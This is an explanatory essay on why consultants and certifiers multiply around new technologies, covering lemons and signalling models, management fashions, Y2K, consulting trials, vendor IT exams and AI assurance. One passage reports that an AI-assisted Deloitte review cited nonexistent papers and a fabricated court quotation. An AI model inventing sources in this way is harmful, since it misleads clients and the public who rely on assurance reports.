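# Consultancy and certification booms around new technologies, and their lessons for AI assurance

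## What do consultants and certifiers sell, and why do they multiply around a new technology?

A company that wants to use an unfamiliar technology usually has to buy help before it can judge its quality. Consultancy (the sale of advice and expert labour) and certification (a third party's statement that a person, organisation, process or product meets set requirements) both offer to address this problem. Both have repeatedly grown quickly around new technologies and methods such as office networks, quality management, agile software development and cloud computing. AI assurance, the newest of these markets, means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, can be trusted.

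Suppose a hospital group plans to buy software for reading X-rays, and nobody on its staff has installed such software. Two consultants bid for the work, one with ten years in clinical computing and one who entered the field last spring. Their proposals look much alike because the beginner can copy the vocabulary, and the hospital lacks the knowledge to tell them apart. References help only a little when the technology is so new that few projects have run long enough for problems to appear.

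### The products and the chain of payment

The hospital, its staff and its suppliers can spend money on several different things, which sellers do not always keep apart.

| Product | What the payer gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A consultant's recommendations or labour | The client |
| Training | A course, often with a certificate of attendance | The learner or the employer |
| Personal certificate | A document in an individual's name, usually after a course, an exam or both | The candidate or the employer |
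| Organisational certificate | A document in a company's name, usually after an audit of its procedures | The company under audit |
| Attestation | An accountant's signed opinion on claims a company makes about itself, such as a SOC 2 report on data security | The company making the claims |
| Accreditation | A recognised authority's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial | The certifier |

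The last row causes the most confusion. People in British construction often use "accreditation" and "certification" interchangeably, according to FM Business Daily's *Accreditation vs certification* (2026). kmu.admin.ch's *Accreditation and certification*, a Swiss government page for small businesses, defines certification as confirmation of compliance with requirements, and accreditation as confirmation that an assessor is competent to assess. A software supplier that has passed an audit therefore holds a certificate, while only the firm that audited it can hold an accreditation.

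Many people also use "training certificate" and "personnel certification" as synonyms, and the two can look the same on a CV. The American accreditor IAS distinguishes them in *ISO/IEC Standard 17024*. A training certificate may record only attendance, while certification in the strict sense requires somebody to test the candidate against a set standard.

Some standards cannot support a certificate because they contain only guidance, and an auditor needs requirements to audit against. ANSI's *It's crystal clear* (2010) gives two examples from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 9001, on quality management, contains requirements, and certifiers audit companies against them. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, contains none. ISO 9001 is also a management-system standard. It governs how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews itself, but does not set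 requirements for the quality of its products, so the hospital's supplier could hold a valid ISO 9001 certificate and still make a poor X-ray reader.

The parties form a chain that begins with the scheme owner, the body that writes the requirements for a certificate and controls its name. ISO writes the requirements for ISO 9001 and sells the text, but stresses that it does not issue certificates. Trainers sell courses on the text. A company that wants the certificate often pays a consultant to prepare its documents, then pays a certifier to audit them. The certifier pays an accreditor. In Britain, the only accreditor appointed by the government is UKAS, which says its role is to "check the checkers". The Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international association of accreditors, sets the common framework for bodies like UKAS.

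The final buyer in this chain, the hospital, reads the certificate and pays these parties only through the supplier's prices. The certifier's fee comes from the company it judges. This client-pays model gives the certifier a reason to keep that company happy. The chain is often shorter for personal certificates, since a software company can write the exam, license the trainers and issue the certificate itself.

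### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) examines what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example, chosen for clarity rather than realism, is used cars. Suppose a car's quality, *x*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The owner values the car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both. But only the owner knows *x*. At a price *p*, owners will sell only cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, and so will not pay *p* for it. The same is true at every price low enough that some owners keep their cars, so no cars are sold. If owners knew as little as buyers, every car could be sold, and Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit of value per car.

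Akerlof's model of the used-car market can also be applied to consultants. The most experienced consultants have other well-paid work, so if clients will pay only what an average consultant is worth, the best stay away. Average quality then drops, and clients learn to pay even less. But the model doesn't fit exactly. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas a beginner in a new field may sincerely believe he is an expert. Akerlof's market also shrinks or vanishes, while the market for advice on a new technology usually grows, so something must be sustaining it.

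Akerlof lists institutions that can counteract buyers' uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying. His example of a chain restaurant on an American highway fits the large consulting firms rather well. Travellers use the chain because they do not know the local places, while local people usually know somewhere they prefer. He also names licences and certificates, from the barber's licence to the Nobel Prize. But he warns that the certifying body must be credible, or its certificates will harm even the able people who hold them. He adds that such institutions tend to be large, so concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own" can develop.

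A certificate can inform a buyer only if it is a signal, meaning something observable that is harder to obtain without the quality the buyer cannot see. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) states the condition for signals in hiring: people with more ability must need less money, time or effort to acquire them. If everyone needs the same amount and gets the same reward, everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

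Spence's worked example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Education at level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second *y*/2, and it teaches neither group anything. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less able workers don't study if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, and the more able workers do if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2, so the credential separates the two groups. At a threshold of 1.5, for example, a less able worker would net 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a more able worker would net 1.25 by studying. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, a less able worker nets 1.5 by studying, so both groups study and the credential no longer separates them.

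An easy exam does little to separate experts from beginners. Both pay the same fee, so among those who can afford it, only the difference in preparation separates them, and that difference is small if a weekend of memorising is enough to pass. Similarly, an organisational certificate is informative to the extent that a badly run company must spend more money and effort to pass the audit than a well-run one. A higher threshold is not always better. In Spence's example, a threshold of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1, and able people must do more to earn the same wage. A signal can also be useful for one kind of job and useless for another, because ease in obtaining it may be correlated with the ability one job needs but not with the ability the other needs.

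Spence's model also assumes that the employer hires repeatedly, sees how each worker turns out, and revises any belief that experience contradicts, so a credential that predicted nothing would lose its wage premium after a few rounds of hiring. A hospital that buys one X-ray system in a decade can't learn this way, and in the first years of a technology hardly anyone else has useful results to share with it. Worthless certificates can therefore last longest when a technology is new and rarely bought, which is also when buyers most want certificates.

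### Why the sellers multiply

These two models explain why buyers want a signal, but not why everyone suddenly wants the same one in some years. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) offers an explanation from organisation theory. It defines a management fashion as a temporary, widely shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of good management. Shareholders, employees and other interested parties expect managers to use efficient methods and keep improving on them, but it is often unclear which methods are efficient. Managers who cannot prove that they are managing well can at least use techniques that others believe in. Because keeping the same techniques forever would not look like progress, there is always demand for new ones.

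Abrahamson uses the term "fashion setters" for the suppliers, namely consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools. He based his four-stage model of how they produce fashions on studies of the publishing, record and film industries.

1. *Creation.* Somebody invents a technique or rediscovers a forgotten one. Abrahamson thinks that working managers create most of them.
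2. *Selection.* Fashion setters pick the few they expect to sell. He concedes that researchers know virtually nothing about how they choose.
3. *Processing.* They build the argument for it, which has to establish that a gap in performance is urgent and that this technique is the best way to close it. The support ranges from a story about a few successful companies to a well-tested theory.
4. *Dissemination.* Books, magazines and seminars carry the argument to managers.

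His main case is the quality circle, a regular meeting at which workers discuss how to improve quality. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate put adoption among the Fortune 500 at 90%. A later survey indicated that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 adopters had dropped them by 1987. The number of press articles about quality circles rose steeply, began to fall after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. The adoption figures come from separate surveys and don't track one fixed group of companies, but differences in sampling probably don't explain so large a swing. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management fashion*, returned to this case and traced the shape of the wave to when different kinds of promoter began, continued and stopped promoting quality circles.

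Abrahamson argues that managers adopt new techniques partly because technical and economic change opens real gaps in performance that they want to close. He accepts that high-status companies drop a technique once lesser ones have copied it, and that frustrated managers grasp at cures, but he rejects the reading of this as a theory of gullible managers and cynical consultants. *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, goes further and leaves out persuasion altogether. Its computer model contains firms and consultants with limited foresight who imitate their most successful peers. On that view, a consultant who moves into a booming field may be following fashion as much as the client is.

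Swanson and Ramiller (1997), in *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation*, proposed a related idea for information technology. They defined an organizing vision as "a focal community idea for the application of information technology in organizations" (quoted in Kim and Miranda, 2018, *20 Years Old but Still a Teenager*). Vendors, consultants, journalists and early users develop the vision together, largely by talking about it. The vision interprets the technology, so that people know what it is for, and legitimates it, so that a manager can defend buying it. It also mobilises a market, which includes consultants and trainers, by showing people what roles there are to fill and what there is to sell. The hesitant majority who buy after the pioneers rely on the vision most.

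Ramiller and Swanson (2003), in *Organizing Visions for Information Technology and the Information Systems Executive Response*, studied the executives who have to decide which buzzwords deserve money. These executives judge the vision behind a buzzword by whether they can make sense of it, whether they believe it, how important it seems and how much it would require them to change current practice.

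A vision can also fail. Around 2000 many firms promoted application service provision, the rental of software that ran on the provider's computers. Kim and Miranda cite a 2004 study that attributed the idea's collapse to an incoherent vision. This is suggestive, but it is one case explained after the event, and cloud providers later sold much the same service with great success. The theory has been illustrated more than tested. Kim and Miranda judged it to be at an intermediate stage of development "at best". In *Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world* (Swanson, Ramiller and Wang, 2025), the theory's originators found more than 150 publications on some 46 technologies but little influence outside their own field.

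Demand can also grow without any shared belief, for example because of a deadline. Abrahamson's definition excludes swings that a regulator causes by requiring a technique and later dropping the requirement, but sellers can profit from them just as well. A fixed date makes every affected company look for help in the same few months. The number of experienced people cannot rise that fast, so much of the extra supply has to come from beginners, when buyers have the least time to check them.

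Procurement clauses work in a similar way. UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation* reports that public and private organisations increasingly specify accredited certification in their contracts. UKAS has an interest in saying so because it sells the accreditation, but the mechanism is clear. Once a large customer requires a certificate, suppliers need it to bid, whatever they or the customer think it shows, and they may require it of their own suppliers.

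Consultants and certifiers can also enter the market easily. A management consultant generally needs no licence, and even a certifier can start work without anyone's approval. ISO recommends that certifiers follow the international standard for their work, but each certifier decides for itself whether to seek accreditation (ISO, *How to become a certification body*). UKAS (2022) referred to thousands of certification providers in the United Kingdom, where the government recognises only one accreditor. A buyer who sees a certificate therefore still has to find out whether the certifier is accredited.

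### What the followers of fashion gained

Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, provides some evidence on whether following technology fashions benefits companies. The study followed 109 large American companies over about a decade. All had appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1994 and 2003, featured in *Fortune* magazine's rankings of admired companies, and answered an annual survey about their technology budgets. The study covered eight once-fashionable technologies, including e-commerce, customer relationship management and application service provision. Wang separately measured how often the press mentioned a company alongside a technology whose popularity was rising and how much the company budgeted for such technologies.

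Being mentioned in the press alongside a new technology improved a company's reputation, even if the company had not invested in it. A 1% rise in these mentions was associated with a 0.52% higher reputation score the next year and with about 0.27% more pay for the chief executive. The mentions made no difference to performance, which Wang measured as the sum of returns on assets, equity and sales. Investing in the technology was also associated with a better reputation. Chief executives were paid roughly $45,000 more for every $1 million invested, regardless of the company's performance. Performance was lower in the year after the investment and higher by the third year. Companies that adopted a technology after its press coverage had peaked gained nothing in reputation.

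One of Wang's estimates may be too large. Wang associates each $1 million of investment with 0.66 points of reputation on a scale from 1 to 10, so about $14 million would take a company from the bottom to the top. The direction of the results is more believable than that figure. The third-year gain could also have another explanation, because a company with a capable technology department may be more likely both to invest early and to do well later. The sample consists of large, well-known firms. A small company may not survive the bad first year, and it has less reputation to gain from a mention in the press.

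Even so, the result supports people who think well of these booms. Most of the eight technologies, Wang notes, became part of ordinary work after the excitement passed, whereas many companies that adopted quality circles later abandoned them and kept little of the benefit. A buyer who waited for the excitement to fade would have avoided some disruption but also delayed the gain.

The wider case for booms is that consultants can act sooner than universities or regulators. A university needs evidence before it can teach a subject, and a regulator needs a settled practice before it can write rules. A consultant needs only a client, and can apply the lessons of one hospital's mistakes at the next within weeks. Some evidence that academics lag comes from a 1988 study of writing about corporate culture, cited by Abrahamson, in which the popular management press shaped the language of the academic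 press and not the reverse. He allows, however, that scholars may have borrowed the language on purpose to reach managers. The difference in speed has probably grown. *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* (Abrahamson and Piazza, 2020) concludes that social media and constant internet access have radically changed how practitioners look for and adopt new practices.

Knowledge can survive the end of a fashion. Abrahamson treats quality circles as a forerunner of the total quality movement, so a company could drop the name and keep working on the problem. He gives job enrichment, the redesign of jobs to make them more varied and responsible, as an example of a fashion that had solid research behind it from the start. In Akerlof's model, someone who can tell good cars from bad, and will guarantee the good ones, makes trades possible that would otherwise never happen,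 and earns a living from the difference. A competent adviser does the same for the hospital. So does an honest certificate, even one that taught its holder nothing, if it steers an unqualified person away from work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

This case depends on the rapidly shared knowledge being correct. Abrahamson distinguishes real collective learning from "superstitious" learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the result. Both kinds spread equally fast, through the same seminars and magazines. In Wang's data, reputation and pay rose within a year, but performance improved only by the third. For about two years, a company, its consultants and the journalists writing about them would therefore all have had encouraging news whether or not the technology was going to work.

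## Do consultants hired for a new method or technology improve results?

Consultants can improve results, but the most reliable evidence comes from trials in which they taught long-established practices to badly managed firms. The evidence on new methods and technologies is much thinner, and two booms of the 1990s show why. Consultants sold different things under the name "business process re-engineering". Those hired for year 2000 computer repairs had a definite job, but nobody could observe what would have happened without them.

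### Re-engineering

Business process re-engineering (BPR) means redesigning the steps in an organisation's work from scratch rather than improving them bit by bit. For example, an insurer whose claims pass through five departments might instead give each claim to a single employee with a computer. The American management writers Michael Hammer and James Champy popularised the idea in the early 1990s, and it became a management fashion, as quality circles had a decade earlier. Some critics thought it added little to the "scientific management" that Frederick Taylor had proposed at the start of the twentieth century.

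Benders, van den Berg and van Bijsterveld (1998), in *Hitch-hiking on a hype*, found that Dutch consultants used the label "business process re-engineering" (BPR) for commercial reasons and were pragmatic about what it covered. Working closely with their clients, they dropped parts of the original concept and added parts of others. Two companies could therefore each buy a "BPR project" and receive quite different work.

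A consultant who leaves out the parts of a fashionable method that don't suit a company may be giving good advice. But the buyer learns little from the method's name. A firm could truthfully claim experience of twenty re-engineering projects in which it had mostly done the same work as before. If the projects have little in common, researchers also learn little from a success rate for re-engineering, because it averages over different treatments. And a consultant can explain away any failure by saying that the client never really re-engineered.

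### The year 2000 repairs

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a specific fault in many older programs, which stored a year as two digits. In 1999 such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1950 as 99 − 50, or 49. A year later it would calculate 00 − 50, or −50. Such errors could affect pensions, interest payments or delivery dates. Programmers had to find these dates in old code, correct them and test the result before 1 January 2000.

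American companies and government agencies spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem between 1995 and 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999). Spending peaked at about $32 billion in 1998 (Nextgov, 1999). The federal government's share was about $8 billion, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). Consultants' fees were only part of this spending.

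Companies found it hard to predict what their Year 2000 work would cost. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists earlier and later estimates for ten large companies, and all ten companies' estimates rose. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. The total rose from about $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion, taking the midpoint where a company gave a range. These totals alone don't show whether companies discovered more faulty code as they looked or their suppliers found more to sell them.

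The work also needed more programmers than the United States had. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* describes a shortage so severe that American companies hired programmers from India on contract. The fixed deadline made the shortage worse.

Buyers also wanted assurance that products and repairs would work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*, Congress told the Department of Defense to buy products that could handle the new dates, or that the vendor could fix at a reasonable cost. It also gave the department $5 million to validate repair tools and methods. This resembled certification, because someone other than the seller did the checking. But an organisation could use a validated tool and still not be ready. A certificate of readiness could have reassured a bank's customers in 1999, but it would have been of little use after New Year's Day, when they could see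 whether the bank's systems worked.

Serious Y2K failures were rare, and the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), is subtitled "Crisis Averted". But we would expect few serious failures both if the repairs had worked and if the fault had never been very dangerous. There is some evidence from before the date that the fault was real. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* cited surveys in which most major firms had already had minor failures because of it. These failures were temporary and fixable, however, so they also give some support to the view that many systems could have been repaired after they broke.

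Commerce Secretary William Daley defended the spending, saying "the potential cost of not doing anything was far greater", Government Executive reported. He was probably right, but a company could also have repaired only its payroll and billing systems. It is hard to know how much of the $100 billion went on repairs that could have waited. Comparing organisations that prepared thoroughly with those that did little would help only somewhat, because the second group may have had fewer old systems and may have used software that suppliers had already corrected for more worried customers.

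The year 2000 date change also happened only once, so a company that overpaid for repairs, unlike the employers in Spence's model, had no chance to choose better the next time.

### What trials and comparisons have found

To measure what a consultant adds, researchers need to compare organisations that had one with similar organisations that did not. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) set up such a comparison among textile firms near Mumbai in *Does Management Matter?*. Of 66 firms of a suitable size, industry and location, 17 agreed to take part, with 20 plants between them. The researchers randomly assigned the plants to treatment and control groups. Accenture, a large international consulting firm, spent a month diagnosing problems in the treatment plants and then four months helping managers fix them. The control plants received only the month of diagnosis, because the researchers needed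 data from them.

Accenture taught ordinary factory management, such as inventory control, quality control and production planning. Comparable firms in Europe, the United States and Japan had used the basic procedures for decades, but most of the Indian firms had not. The final version of *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports that the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year and led firms to open more plants within three years.

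Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few had spread between firms. The most common reasons for dropping a practice included a change of manager and directors' lack of time. The sample is small, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gain to anything except the consulting. Because the firms paid nothing, the trial doesn't show whether they would have been willing to buy the advice.

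The clients in a Mexican trial were much smaller, averaging about 14 employees. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, worked with a public training institute in the state of Puebla. Of the 432 firms that applied for subsidised consulting, 150 were randomly selected and offered four hours a week for a year, at between 10% and about 30% of the market price. The full price would have averaged $11,856 per firm.

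Only 80 of the 150 firms accepted. Before the consultants arrived, these 80 were already far more productive than the 70 that declined, selling roughly 2.4 times as much for the same staff and assets. A simple comparison of clients with non-clients would have mixed this earlier difference, called a selection effect, with the effect of the consulting. The researchers avoided this mistake by comparing all 150 firms that received an offer with the 282 that did not.

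After a year, firms offered consulting had higher productivity and return on assets by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the firms differ). Their profits were higher by about a tenth, though the results for profits and return on assets depend on the statistical method and how extreme values are treated. Social security records for the five years from 2010 show that the offer led to 57% more employees and a 72% larger wage bill.

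Those last figures may be too high. The estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with a modest effect, and the researchers could match only about 57% of the firms to the records. Mexican firms do not always register all their workers, and keeping formal accounts was one of the few practices that clearly improved, so some of the "new" employees might be existing workers whom the firms had only just registered. Bruhn and colleagues also acknowledge that an earlier trial of one-to-one consulting, with very small firms, found that it did harm in the short run and had no effect in the long run.

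The evidence from English hospitals is less favourable to consultants. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues followed between 120 and 128 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run acute hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), over the four financial years from 2009/10. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants. The study measured efficiency mainly with an index of unit costs, on which a score of 110 means that a trust's costs are 10% above the national average for the same mix of patients.

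Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient, after the researchers allowed for the previous year's efficiency, the size of the trust, its location and several other factors. Each £100,000 spent on consulting was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points in the index and, on a second measure, about £880 in extra costs. By contrast, the Management Consultancies Association, the British trade body, claims that clients can expect a return of £6 for every £1 in fees.

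The two estimates for hospitals don't fit together well. The trusts spent about £39 billion in the last year of the study, or roughly £325 million each, so 0.1 points on the index should correspond to something like £300,000, not £880. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Its cause is also uncertain, because a trust may hire consultants when it expects problems. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested for this in several ways and found no sign that poor efficiency led to more consulting. They still call for caution about cause and effect, and nobody assigned consultants to hospitals at random. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that consulting brought these hospitals large average savings within a year or so.

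The hospitals seem to have kept hiring consultants despite poor results. Some of the same researchers later found that past spending on consultants strongly predicts further spending, even where performance did not improve, according to a summary by PolicyBristol, the University of Bristol's policy unit. Outsourcing and the private financing of hospital buildings also had worse efficiency outcomes when consultants advised on them.

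A much larger dataset from Belgium shows more favourable results. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) used tax records from 2002 to 2023 to identify clients of the ten largest strategy and management consultancies. It compared firms that sharply increased their spending on these consultancies with similar firms that did not. Value added per worker, a measure of labour productivity, was 3.6% higher on average over the next five years, and wages were 2.7% higher. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital, did not rise on average. This study was not randomised either, so some of the gain may come from firms that were about to improve anyway.

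### Why the results differ

The Indian firms had the most obvious room for improvement. Their consultants knew roughly what good stock control looked like, because they could rely on decades of experience with the same practices in other factories. In Belgium, too, firms that started out less productive gained more. Hospital trusts buy many kinds of advice, some of it on strategy or financing deals, where consultants may have no proven answer to pass on. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the studies directly compared established practices with new ones.

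The length of a consulting project may matter less than the kind of help the consultants give. The Indian plants had five months of consulting and the Mexican firms a year, and in both cases the consultants helped carry out their own recommendations. But most Belgian engagements also lasted no more than a year, and productivity still rose. The hospital accounts record only what each trust spent, so they don't distinguish one long project from several short ones.

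The trials also differed in who chose the task. In India, the researchers paid the whole bill to control what the consultants did. They expected firms that paid a share to steer the work towards other subjects, such as marketing or finance. In Mexico, the owner and consultant chose the focus together after a day of diagnosis, and the firms still improved, so consulting can work when the client helps define the task.

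In both trials, an outside party cared whether the work was useful. The Mexican institute rejected two of the eleven consulting firms that bid, because their references from former clients were inadequate. It required regular paperwork, and owners could complain when they came in each quarter to pay their share. In India, each firm had to commit a day a week of senior managers' time. An ordinary client has to arrange all this for itself, and may know too little about the subject to do it well.

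Clients may also hire consultants for reasons other than efficiency. When Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants about the purpose of consulting, 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed that it mainly helps managers carry out difficult decisions they already favour, by reducing resistance and lending the decisions legitimacy. A hospital board that hires a well-known firm to defend a merger may get the support it wanted even if unit costs don't fall.

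### Advice on AI

AI consulting differs from the Indian trial in most of these respects. The methods are new, the client often cannot say what it needs, and there is usually no outside party to check the consultant. But some of the advice applies old management practices to a new subject, such as helping a hospital list the AI systems it uses, decide who is responsible for each one, and keep records of failures. The trials give some reason to expect this kind of advice to help, but much less reason to trust a consultant's opinion on how a new kind of system will behave.

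The large accounting firms sell advice on AI and have started to use it heavily themselves. Deloitte plans to invest $3 billion in generative AI by the end of its 2030 financial year (Fortune, 2025). In a survey of the profession by the French business school emlyon, 72% of consultants used AI every day (*Consulting Barometer*, 2026).

KPMG's Canadian firm offers clients help with governing AI and cites its own certification to ISO 42001, a management-system standard for AI, as a qualification. Schellman, an outside accredited certifier, carried out the audit. Stephanie Terrill, who leads the Canadian firm's digital transformation work, said that certification "gives us first-hand experience so we can better support clients". Kareem Sadek, who leads its work on trusted AI, also said the firm could share its practical experience.

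A client that wants the same certificate has good reason to prefer an adviser who has been through the audit and knows which documents take longest to prepare. But the certificate covers how KPMG governs its own use of AI, not whether it gives good advice or makes its clients' systems safer. It also comes from a single audit of a large accounting firm, whose problems may have little in common with those of a hospital buying software to read X-rays.

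KPMG also cites its own survey, in which 82% of Canadian business leaders said worries about data security, privacy and risk were making them pause or slow parts of their AI strategy. These worries may well be justified, but such a survey also helps create the sense of urgency that, in Abrahamson's model, sellers of a new technique depend on.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the rules and computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers automatically. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the job as an "independent assurance review". Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, described widespread problems with the system. It also cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, apparently because Deloitte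 had used AI to help write it.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media, according to the Associated Press in Newsday (2025). After a journalist's enquiry, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote to Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for a response by the end of the day. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte later corrected the report and refunded more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract's value of about A$440,000.

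Neither Deloitte's own checks nor the department's caught the false references, which anyone could have found by looking up the sources. Deloitte could still have been right about the welfare system. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field and the report was public. Much consulting advice stays private, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often such errors occur. A mistaken judgment about risk would also be harder to spot than a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

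One case isn't enough to judge Deloitte's other work, and KPMG's certificate doesn't show that its advice is good. Better evidence on the quality of AI advice would cover many clients and record what changed after the consultants left. The Indian, Mexican and English studies all predate the current AI boom. The Belgian data run to 2023 but exclude Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms, because most of their revenue comes from audit, tax and similar work that the researchers could not separate from consulting. Consultants in the Belgian survey also reported that a notable share of projects have no formal measure of success, so even the client may have no record from which to judge the advice.

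## What did computer vendors' exams, from Novell to the cloud, show about skill?

A client that cannot judge a consultancy's past work can still ask whether its staff have passed an exam. Computer companies have offered such exams since 1989, when Novell, whose software let office computers share files and printers, issued the first Certified Novell Engineer (CNE) certificate. The best evidence suggests that personal certificates help some newcomers find work or earn more, and that they are a sign of a better worker only while passing takes some money or effort.

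### From office networks to the cloud

*A Parallel Postsecondary Universe* (Adelman, 2000) surveyed this market for the U.S. Department of Education. By early 2000, about 1.6 million people had earned about 2.4 million computing certificates, most of them since 1997. Novell had certified about 175,000 engineers and 370,000 administrators. The Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer (MCSE), a certificate for people who run networks on Microsoft's software, had 35,000 holders in the autumn of 1997 and 280,000 in June 2000.

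Vendors set the content of the exams, and testing companies gave them at about 5,000 sites in 140 countries. A typical exam lasted 45 minutes to two hours and was mostly multiple choice. Each exam cost $50 to $250, and a certificate could require as many as eight or nine exams. Courses cost much more, from about $1,400 to almost $8,000 for MCSE preparation in the Washington area, although many candidates taught themselves from books.

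Vendors' certificates expired when the product changed. Novell told its engineers to pass an exam on its latest software by 31 August 2000 or lose the title. Microsoft had announced the replacement of 27 of its exams as of January that year. Adelman noted that the computer science test American universities used for graduate admissions had not had a major content review since 1982. Vendors' exams were therefore more up to date than much of what universities offered, but they tied a person's qualification to one company's fortunes. Banyan, a smaller maker of network software, had issued about 900 certificates by the end of 1998 and gave up its network business less than two years later.

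The cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, kept most of this arrangement. In 2025 an associate-level exam in the United States cost $150 from Amazon and $165 from Microsoft. Google charged $200 for a professional-level exam. Amazon's certificates lasted three years, and Google's professional certificates lasted two. Microsoft's associate certificates lasted one year, but holders could renew them for free with an unsupervised online test.

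In 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began letting certificate holders extend a certificate by a year through training and practical exercises instead of another exam. This is a sensible way to keep engineers familiar with new products, but it is weaker evidence of skill than an exam, because people can finish a course without mastering it. AI products now have similar exams, and companies sell preparation for them. Tutorials Dojo's *AWS SysOps Renamed to AWS Certified CloudOps Engineer* carries an advertisement for $4.99 practice exams for a "Claude Certified Architect" certificate.

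### Why employers paid for them

Employers in the 1990s treated certificates as useful but rarely essential. Adelman read about 3,500 job advertisements in the *Washington Post* from 1998 and 1999. About one in eight mentioned a computing certificate, as an advantage rather than a requirement, while one in five asked for a degree. A recruiter at a careers fair said a degree reduced the risk of a bad hire somewhat, but experience reduced it "immensely".

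Yet employers often paid for the exams. In Microsoft's 1997 survey of its certificate holders, 57% said their employer had covered the full cost. Novell surveyed 135 North American companies in 1999 and put the average cost of certifying an employee at $3,121 for classes, travel and tests, plus $1,933 in lost working time. A company might pay this much because it expects the employee to learn something, or because it needs the certificate itself.

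Partner programmes create the second kind of demand. Large software and cloud companies rely on outside consultancies to install their products, and commonly rank these partners in tiers. A higher tier may bring discounts, introductions to customers and a badge for the consultancy's website. To reach it, the consultancy must usually employ a set number of certified people, among other conditions.

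Suppose a tier requires ten certified engineers and a consultancy has nine. One more pass could be worth a year of discounts and sales leads, so the firm has good reason to send whichever employee can pass soonest, even if someone else will do the work. An eleventh certificate would not change its tier. If one of the ten threatens to leave, she can ask for more money than her skills alone would justify. A hospital that hires the consultancy for its badge knows that the firm employs ten certified people, but not whether any of them will work on the hospital's system.

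### "Paper" engineers and leaked questions

People in the industry began to use the term "paper MCSE" for someone who had passed Microsoft's exams but could not run a network. A diligent candidate with no experience could become one without cheating, by memorising a study guide. The Library of Congress held 233 preparation books and study guides for the MCSE alone.

Memorising became much easier when candidates could see the questions in advance. Websites known as "braindumps" collected what people remembered from their exams. In 2000, Adelman saw them as evidence of a spirit of cooperation, in which strangers set one another sample problems. By then, Robert Keppel was selling Microsoft's exams with the answers.

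Keppel ran his business through the websites cheet-sheets.com and cheetsheets.com, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Trade Secrets from Microsoft Corporation*. From January 2001 he bought copies of exams from someone in Pakistan who had photographed or filmed them at a test site. Starting in July 2000, his main sales account took in about $757,000 from exams belonging to Microsoft, Cisco and other companies, and he put $112,000 of the proceeds towards a Ferrari. Vaas (2003), in *Brain-Dump Site Owner Sentenced to Prison Time*, reports that he pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets and that a federal court sentenced him to 12 months and one day in prison. The court also ordered him to pay Microsoft $500,000. According to Nagel (2003), in *"Braindump" Site Owner Sentenced*, he was the first owner of such a site to be criminally convicted for selling exam questions.

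Microsoft had spent about $100,000 developing each test. Prosecutors said cheating could also hurt its sales, because a company that hires someone who cheated, and then finds that its systems don't work, tends to blame Microsoft's product and becomes reluctant to buy more. This gives a vendor a commercial reason to prevent cheating on its exams, which a certifier with no product to sell may lack. But a vendor also benefits from having as many people as possible trained on its product, and a harder exam works against that.

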